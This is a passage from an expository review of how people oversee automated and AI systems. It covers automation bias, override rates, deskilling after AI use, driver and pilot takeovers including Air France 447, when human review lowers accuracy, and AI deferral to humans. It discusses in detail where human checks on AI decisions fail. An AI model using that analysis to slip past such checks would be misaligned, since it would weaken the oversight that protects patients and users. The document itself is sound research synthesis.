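*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) gave misleading advice to non-experts doing an art task and to participants in a professional dermatology task. Accuracy on the misleading cases fell from 51 to 34 percent in the art task, but only from 51 to 44 percent in dermatology. When the advice was wrong, the dermatology participants kept their own correct answers 85 percent of the time. But when they were wrong and the advice was right, they adopted it only 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent in the art task. They seem to have kept their own answers almost regardless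 of the advice, so a test with only bad advice would have made their judgement look better than it was.

People sometimes reject a machine's correct recommendation and sometimes accept a wrong one. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who were initially wrong kept their answer about half the time when the AI was right, and those who were initially right switched about a third of the time when the AI was wrong.

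Professionals sometimes doubt a machine more readily than a colleague. In many breast screening programmes, a second reader reviews each mammogram after a first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI with second readers who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was 80.8 percent with the AI as first reader and 85.0 percent with a person, mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

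The best-known example from outside medicine is child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a computer's risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the computer to miscalculate some scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a miscalculated score, though they couldn't see the correct one.

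The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. But the physicians in the planted-error trials had a written case too, so access to other information can't be the whole explanation. The Allegheny result also doesn't prove that the staff made better decisions, because even the correct score is only a prediction.

### Overrides outside the laboratory

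People often override some systems. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and in 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that doctors had overridden 53 percent of more than 157,000 such alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. They judged 92 percent of the allergy alert overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the overrides of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A doctor who has dismissed many pointless allergy warnings may well dismiss the next kidney warning too.

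Deference to a machine can fall over time as well as grow. Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that judges changed their bail decisions considerably at first, but then drifted back towards their old habits.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot. Before some consultations, the chatbot prepared an assessment of the patient. The researchers compared doctors' notes from these consultations with notes written without the chatbot, and could tell them apart hardly better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's output. The evidence seems weaker than that, because if the chatbot mostly wrote what a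 doctor would have written anyway, copied notes would look the same as independent ones. Only cases where the chatbot and an unaided doctor would have disagreed could show whether doctors were copying.

People who use AI agents face a similar problem many times an hour. A programmer can usually have a coding agent ask before each action, or let it run and interrupt it when necessary. A programmer who clicks "yes" to 200 requests in a row may have less control in practice than one who lets the agent run, watches it and stops it before it deletes the wrong folder. The share of requests that users approve is therefore a poor measure of who is in charge, especially because most of the requests are probably harmless.

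### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a machine is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers A and B each see all 1,000 and override 20.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases overridden | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2 of 950 | 18 of 950 |
| Cases correct in the end | 966 (96.6%) | 934 (93.4%) |

Both have an override rate of 2 percent, but A improves on the machine's 95 percent and B makes it worse. A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell them apart. The rate also doesn't show whether A and B are thinking for themselves, because a reviewer who works out every answer independently will still agree with a good machine nearly all the time.

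Splitting the overrides by whether the machine was right is more informative. Let *w* be the share of the machine's wrong answers that a reviewer overrides and *r* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overrides. The difference *w* − *r* measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. For A it is 36 − 0.2, or about 36 percentage points, and for B it is 4 − 1.9, or about 2. A reviewer who overrode 20 cases at random would, on average, score zero and catch one wrong answer, while B caught two. Even A let 32 of the machine's 50 mistakes through, so the machine's answer still became the decision in most of the cases where it was wrong.

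People can override a machine often and still be poor at telling when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75 percent of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5 percent. About two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. With one interface, participants overrode 43.8 percent of wrong advice and 32.2 percent of right advice, a difference of 11.6 points. With another, they overrode 35.4 percent of wrong advice and 22.6 percent of right advice, a difference of 12.8 points. Participants overrode the AI less often with the second interface, but they were hardly better at telling when it was wrong.

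Experts can do far better. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a majority of the radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times and were right 76 times. But this counts only disagreements shared by at least five radiologists, and hospitals rarely have five people check one X-ray.

Separating correct overrides from mistaken ones requires knowing the right answer, which is often hard. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) used 50 medical images with existing labels. Judged by those labels, participants wrongly followed the AI in 15.6 percent of trials. This fell to 11.4 percent once the researchers dropped 23 ambiguous images, and to 7.8 percent once they replaced the labels with those of an independent radiologist. Half of the apparent overreliance came from unclear images and wrong labels. A hospital that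 judged its physicians against an unreliable record of the correct dose could also overestimate how often they wrongly follow the machine.

### Finding out what the person would have done

People sometimes agree with a wrong machine because they find the same cases difficult, not because they defer to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. An AI suggested diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8 percent of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8 percent of those where they couldn't. Seeing the suggestions may therefore account for only 17 percentage points of the agreement, and the experiment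 was too small to rule out chance as the explanation for even that difference. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

Some measures of overreliance include errors that people would have made without the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) had tutors and members of the public judge teaching decisions, and counted people as over-relying on the AI whenever both they and the AI were wrong. By that measure, tutors who saw only the AI's answer over-relied on it 66 percent of the time, and members of the public 75.5 percent. People who saw no AI answer were also sometimes wrong on the same questions, though significantly less often, so the AI caused only some of the errors.

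Recording each person's judgement before and after the machine's advice shows who changed their mind and whether the change helped. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* (2026), radiologists changed 128 of 500 diagnoses after seeing a language model's suggestion, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy in reading X-rays by 13.4 points and that wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points, or by 9.6 among students. However, people who have just committed to an answer may resist the advice more than people who see the machine's answer first, so this method probably understates how much people defer in ordinary use.

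Time per case is easier to collect and can expose approvals made too quickly to be real checks, but a physician may spend three minutes reading the computer's explanation. The doctors in the family medicine simulation took about 11 percent longer with the AI than without it, but that alone doesn't show whether they were questioning its suggestions or absorbing them.

Planted errors are the most direct test, because the testers know the right answer in advance. Laboratory studies use many of them. Twelve of the 40 later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were three of the six recommendations in the physician trials. People who see that many errors may grow suspicious, in which case they would defer even more to a machine that is wrong once in 200 cases. A hospital could plant errors less often, as long as it withdrew each one before the drug reached a patient, but it would then take a long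 time to get a precise estimate. If a physician caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the physician's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 percent.

All of these tests examine who answers the question the machine presents, but not who decides what the question is. Ru's *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes carrying out the steps of a task from governing it, which includes choosing the goal, setting the criteria and deciding when to stop. Someone can let an AI do most of the work and still govern the task, or do most of the work themselves within a framework the AI supplied. The distinction is theoretical so far, but it fits the computer that proposes patients for intensive care, because a physician could catch every planted error among its proposals and still have no say over the patients it leaves out.

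### Does deference rise suddenly or gradually?

None of these experiments shows a point at which people abruptly stop deciding for themselves, and most couldn't have found one. They compare advice with and without a citation, or two or three levels of experience, which is too few conditions to tell whether people changed gradually or all at once. Resistance to bad advice fell from 92 to 35 percent, the steepest drop in these experiments, but nobody tested anything between a citation and no citation.

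In Skitka's first experiment, about three-quarters of the students followed some of the aid's six wrong instructions and rejected others. If each student had either checked the aid or obeyed it, most would have followed none or all six. This is some evidence against a simple switch from checking to obeying, unless the students changed partway through the session, which their totals don't show. Averages across many people are even less useful, because sudden switches by individuals can disappear in them, as in Gao and Lee's simulations.

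A proper test would follow the same physicians for months while researchers raised the computer's accuracy in small steps and planted a few errors at each step. If there is a threshold, the share of errors that each physician catches should hold fairly steady and then drop sharply. The planted errors are needed because a more accurate computer makes fewer mistakes of its own, so without them it would be hard to tell a physician who had stopped checking from one who had less to correct.

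## How well can people take control back?

A physician who spots a wrong dose still has to take over from the computer and get the dose right. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people may be badly prepared to do this. Her paper is mainly about industrial plants, but most of it also applies to cockpits and hospitals.

### What operators lose

Bainbridge describes designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as possible. Operators keep whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes the rare and difficult cases. They also lose the routine work that would have prepared them for those cases.

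Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while beginners overshoot in both directions. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner, and may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy adjustment. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

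Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency can't do that. People can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens, so they can't rely on watching throughout the shift. Making them write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

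Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it doesn't measure how much worse takeovers become. Later research on drivers, pilots and doctors provides some of those measurements.

### The steps of a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's takeover into noticing a signal, understanding the situation, choosing a response, getting hands and feet to the controls, and acting. On the ward, the physician hears an alarm, works out whether the problem is with the patient or a sensor, chooses a dose, opens the pump's manual screen and enters the number. A physician who mistakes bleeding for a sensor fault can still harm the patient, even if every other step is quick.

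The machine may need preparing as well. With the experimental MIT arm, pulling the control stick began the transfer of control but didn't complete it. The operator had to resolve the mismatch between the stick and the arm before going to standby or letting the program continue.

An infusion pump could have a similar problem. Suppose the computer has gradually raised a patient's norepinephrine to 12 micrograms a minute, but the manual setting is still at 5 from the previous evening. If switching to manual applied the old setting, the dose would fall by more than half before the physician had chosen a dose. A safer pump would keep delivering 12 until the physician confirmed a new one.

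### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all done in driving simulators. Takeover time ran from the request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Averages in the literature ranged from 0.87 seconds, when people had to brake at a red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when a request came with a 60-second countdown. Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review of 25 studies found a mean of 2.96 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds.

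Drivers took longer to take back control when they were holding a device, doing another task that needed their eyes, or facing their first takeover in the experiment. They also took longer when the request was only visual, or when there was no request, than when they heard or felt one. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent, so takeover time partly reflects how long they think they have. Eriksson and Stanton's review gives average times for the four most common time budgets, meaning the time available before the automation reaches its limit:

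| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over took almost three times as long to respond as those given three, but had about twice as much time left. An earlier review of 11 studies, described by Zhang and colleagues, found that longer time budgets led to slower but better takeovers. A faster takeover can be worse if, for example, the driver swerves into an occupied lane after one second instead of checking the mirrors and braking safely after three. According to the same review, less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, while another review suggested that ten seconds was adequate.

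Even if the average driver has enough time, some won't. A few very slow responses pull the mean above the median, and in the studies that reported both, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, with a mean of 3 seconds and the same ratio. The median is then 3/1.123, or 2.67 seconds. The spread σ on the logarithmic scale comes from

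*e*^(σ²/2) = 1.123, so σ ≈ 0.48.

Seven seconds is then about two standard deviations above the median, since ln(7/2.67)/0.48 ≈ 2.0. By this rough calculation, one driver in 44 would take more than seven seconds to begin responding. The average driver would have four seconds to spare, but a manufacturer whose cars made a thousand takeover requests a day could still expect about 23 responses slower than seven seconds.

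The way drivers use the automation can make this worse. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. The cars were at level 2, so the drivers still had to watch the road. Drivers were more likely to look away and do other things than when driving manually, though their mental workload did not differ significantly. Individual studies had found lower, unchanged and higher workload, so the average may hide real differences.

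Together, the two meta-analyses suggest that partial automation encourages some of the behaviour that slows takeovers. Neither measured crashes, so it's less clear how much this matters on the road.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls.

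The trouble probably began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, though the aircraft had not slowed that much. The display was wrong for 29 seconds. About a minute after the trouble started, all three airspeed displays were working and agreed.

The false readings had more lasting effects on the automation. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight control software switched to a mode with fewer protections. The copilot who was flying now had to control the aircraft by hand at 35,000 feet.

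He immediately announced that he had the controls, then made large movements from side to side and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. The other copilot told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose somewhat. But when a stall warning sounded, he pulled up again. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, so the pilot needs to lower the nose.

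The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. During that time the other copilot took control and the first took it back almost at once, but neither announced it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

The stall warning stopped as the stall got worse, because the airspeed readings became invalid. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. A pilot could easily have taken this to mean that lowering the nose was wrong. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

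This was a fast takeover by the measure used in driving studies. The copilot took the controls immediately, and his colleague said within 11 seconds that they had lost the speeds. But they failed to understand the situation and respond correctly. The BEA concluded that the crew didn't connect the lost airspeeds with the right procedure and never diagnosed the stall.

Lost flying skill probably explains only part of what happened. The copilot who was flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings, so he had probably spent most of that time in cruise with the autopilot on. But he had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator four months earlier, and the BEA's 41 recommendations cover cockpit design and simulators as well as pilot training.

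### Do people lose the skill itself?

A person who takes over badly may have lost track of the situation, lost the skill to handle it, or never had that skill. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to study people who have used automation for some time and then have to work without it.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

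The best-known medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marked suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction.

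The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

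The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centre with the highest detection rate before the AI also had the largest drop, and part of that drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

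The drop is harder to interpret because, even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, which was below their rate before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because their baseline is doctors whose unaided performance has already declined. That is possible, but a change in the patients would also lower the rates both with and without AI.

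Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have searched less carefully when it was off, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, rather than forgotten how to find adenomas. They had decades of experience and still worked without AI on some days. In a published response, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) add that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating.

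The most direct follow-up found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 Norwegian doctors over 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. Its measure, slightly different from the Polish study's, was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

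| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors improved while the AI was on. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, their performance after AI was almost the same as before it, with no clear loss or gain in skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes this result less certain.

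*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study in Yokohama by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, also found that detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve. But throughout the study, doctors used AI in some rooms and not in others. *Reply to Henry and East*, the team's 2026 response to critics, acknowledges that this makes the direct effects of AI hard to separate from any skill learned from it. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse, but the Polish result is a good reason to keep checking.

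Automation may also keep beginners from learning a skill in the first place. In a randomised trial that Lenharo describes, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need when the AI got something wrong.

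Some lost skills may no longer matter. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. New methods had made that skill less necessary, but a hospital that expects physicians to take over when a pump fails still needs their dosing skills.

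### Which remedies work?

Mori told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) warn that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design, can make the original problem worse. The evidence is stronger for helping people take over quickly than for helping them take over well.

Earlier warnings are the best-supported way to help people take back control. In driving studies, people take over faster when alerted by sounds and vibrations, and they take over better when they have more time. But a machine can give an early warning only if it can predict that a person will need to take over. A car can often do this when it approaches roadworks, but the Air France crew had no such notice before the autopilot disconnected.

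If a failure allows no time for a person to understand it, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response. Where stopping is safe and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a norepinephrine pump can't safely stop for a patient who depends on it. If neither a reliable automatic response nor a safe shutdown is possible, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues that nobody should build the system. With slightly more time, an operator may be able to keep the system stable with a well-practised response while working out what is wrong.

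Practising failures helps at least with speed. Drivers took over faster when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, although this may be partly because they expected another. Practice doesn't guarantee the right response in a real emergency, since the Air France copilot responded wrongly despite a recent simulator session. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems, because trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

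Regular manual practice makes sense, but there is less direct evidence for it than one might expect. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't feasible. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled work or simulation with the AI off. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on some days, so if their decline was real, those days didn't prevent it. The doctors in Yokohama also alternated between working with and without AI, and their performance didn't decline. Practice may work better if people get feedback on their unaided performance and know that someone is measuring it, but neither study tested this.

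Better displays should help operators understand what they are taking over. Bainbridge suggests showing target values beside actual ones, and making automation fail obviously so that it doesn't hide a growing problem by correcting for it. The Air France stall warning shows how confusing a signal can be when it stops as the danger grows. But checking a display takes effort, and operators may not watch even a good one if failures are rare. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators had to check the computer as well as make the decisions themselves.

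People may therefore need more training when automation is more reliable. A physician who has to take over from a pump every day gets regular practice, but if the pump needs help only once in five years, nearly all the practice has to come from outside routine work.

### When a right to intervene is no longer usable

An operator can keep formal authority after losing the ability to use it. For an intervention to work in time, the operator has to finish every step before the harm occurs:

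*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(choose) + *t*(prepare) + *t*(act) ≤ time available.

Suppose a physician needs 15 seconds to notice a proposed dose, three minutes to review the patient, 30 seconds to choose a different dose and 15 seconds to open the screen and enter it. That takes four minutes, so if the pump starts after two minutes, the physician can't replace the proposed dose with a well-chosen one in time. The physician can still cancel the dose without understanding the case, but canceling could be dangerous if the patient needs the drug. A five-minute window would give the physician enough time, as long as the patient could wait.

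More time wouldn't help a physician who no longer knows how to choose the dose. Ordinary results may not reveal this loss of skill, because the computer usually chooses a good dose. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a similar warning from an editorial that AI could hide gaps in trainee endoscopists' skills until the AI was removed. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. A hospital could test dosing skills in a simulator by switching off the computer partway through a case and checking whether the physician can choose a safe dose before the simulated patient deteriorates.

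## Who should have the last word when the machine is the better judge?

A physician who has the time and skill to change a dose can still change it for the worse. If the computer is right more often than the physician, giving the physician the last word may do patients more harm than good, even if it prevents some serious mistakes. The outcome depends on how well the physician can tell the computer's wrong answers from its right ones.

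### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose the computer decides whether each patient has sepsis, and a physician reviews every answer. Let *e* be the computer's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the physician corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the physician overrides. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one.

Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. Review adds the corrected errors and takes away the spoiled answers, so it changes accuracy by

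*ed* − (1 − *e*)*f*,

which is zero when

*e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*).

Suppose a physician reviewing a computer's answers corrects 60 percent of its errors and changes 3 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. The review lowers accuracy if the computer's error rate is below .03/.63, or about 4.8 percent.

| Computer's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Accuracy without review | Accuracy with review |
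|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 27 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 4.8% | 29 | 29 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 2% | 12 | 29 | 98.0% | 96.3% |

The physician is equally skilled in every row. Review does harm when the computer's error rate is 2 percent because the physician wrongly changes 3 percent of its 980 right answers, or about 29, and corrects 60 percent of its 20 wrong ones, or 12.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *f* to *d*. If the physician grows complacent and overrides half as often, whether the computer is right or wrong, the point stays at 4.8 percent, but review makes less difference. The two reviewers in the earlier example each overrode 20 cases in 1,000, but their ratios are very different. Reviewer A improves the results of any machine that errs in more than about 0.6 percent of cases, while reviewer B improves them only if the machine errs in more than 32 percent.

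Giving real reviewers the last word can reduce accuracy. The override rates given earlier from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* put the break-even point for people using the first interface at an AI error rate of 42 percent or higher. The AI erred in only 25 percent of trials, so these reviewers were at least 13 points less accurate than the AI alone.

A hospital needs to remeasure *d* and *f* as the computer improves, because the computer's remaining errors may be in cases that physicians also find hard. If *d* falls from .60 to .30 and *f* stays the same, the break-even point rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent, so review can stop being worthwhile sooner than the first measurement suggested.

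### When some errors cost more

Missing sepsis is usually worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. Let a missed case cost *M* and a needless treatment cost *K*. When the computer answers "no sepsis", a physician who rightly overrides it prevents a missed case, and one who wrongly overrides it causes a needless treatment. Review of these answers therefore breaks even when the share of them that are wrong is

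*fK*/(*dM* + *fK*).

When the computer answers "sepsis", a right override prevents a needless treatment and a wrong one causes a missed case, so *M* and *K* trade places:

*fM*/(*dK* + *fM*).

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, and *d* and *f* are still .60 and .03 for both answers, the physician should review "no sepsis" answers if more than 0.5 percent of them are wrong, but "sepsis" answers only if more than 33 percent are wrong.

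For the sepsis aid described earlier, 75 percent of the alarms were false, while only 0.4 percent of the patients it did not flag had sepsis. The physician should therefore check the alarms but not the unflagged patients, even though a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If it did twenty times as much harm, checking both would be worthwhile. Checking also takes the physician's time, which raises all of the thresholds at which it becomes worthwhile.

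### How people and AI have performed together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early review of joint performance, covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review comes close to a test of giving people the last word.

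Vaccaro and her co-authors measured differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. Combinations of people and AI performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combinations did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows both patterns, with the same AI accuracy and the same kind of interface across different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People who classified birds with the AI's help beat it by 17 points, so they must have corrected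 at least 63 percent of its errors. With the hotel reviews, if people corrected half of the AI's errors, they must also have changed about 24 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the review can't establish it because it compares different experiments. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected the combined performance of people and AI.

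These experiments mostly predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for newer studies, read them and extract the results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from comparisons that also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

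Whether a hospital should be pleased with such results depends on its alternatives. If the law or its patients rule out an unsupervised computer, the hospital should compare physicians who have the computer's advice with physicians who don't, and the advice usually helps. If the hospital could run the computer alone, giving physicians the last word may be making its decisions worse.

Dividing the work may be better than having both parties judge every case. Only three of the 106 older experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show much. In the newer collection, some division of labour was associated with better results than people alone achieved, and better than whichever of people or AI did best alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

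### Letting the machine decide whom to ask

One way to divide the work is to let the machine decide which cases a person sees. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) surveys two families of methods for this, using diagnosis of the skin cancer melanoma as its example.

In learning to reject, the machine may decline to answer. Its designers set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and *R* for declining. The machine does best by answering when its chance of error is below *R* and declining otherwise. With *R* = .10, it declines to judge any skin lesion for which its chance of error is above 10 percent. The weakness is that the dermatologist may find the same lesions just as hard.

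Learning to defer also takes the dermatologist's ability into account. Developers train the system on past cases that include both the dermatologist's diagnosis and the correct one, so it can estimate whether it or the dermatologist is more likely to err on a new case. If the penalty for asking the dermatologist is *c*, the system should defer when its own chance of error exceeds the dermatologist's by more than *c*. It may therefore keep a very difficult case because the dermatologist would do worse.

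Invented figures for 1,000 lesions show what there is to gain:

| Who decides | Errors on 900 ordinary lesions | Errors on 100 unusual lesions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Dermatologist | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Machine for ordinary lesions, dermatologist for unusual ones | 9 | 12 | 21 |

Although the machine is the better judge overall, giving it the last word on every case leads to nearly twice as many errors as dividing the cases well between it and a person. Even if it recognises only half of the unusual lesions and refers those to a person, the total is 30 errors, compared with the 39 it would make alone.

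People could in principle make the same division by choosing which cases to hand to the machine. Andreas Fügener and colleagues compared delegation in both directions in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), using experiments where people and an AI classified images. The AI was better than the people, but the two together beat the AI alone when it chose which images to pass to them. There was no such gain when people chose which images to pass to the AI. They kept many images they should have passed on because they were poor at judging which ones they could classify correctly, apparently not because they disliked using the AI.

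Current language models can also be selective about involving people, at least in a simple game. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model and a person one figure each in a maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On every turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move and recommend a direction, or let the person move without a recommendation. GPT 5.6 Sol, which solved every maze when playing alone, always made the first move itself when its route was shorter or the routes were equally long. When the person's route was shorter, it gave the person the first move 82.5 percent of the time. Command R, an older model that solved only 22 percent of mazes alone, involved the person 42.5 percent of the time when the person's route was shorter and 55 percent when the routes were equally long.

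A weak model may ask for help often and at the wrong times, so how often a machine asks is a poor sign of how well it shares control. The person's only advantage in this game was a better starting position, which the model could work out from its map. It is much harder to estimate whether a particular physician knows more than the model about a particular patient. The four players also co-wrote the paper, and Li and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

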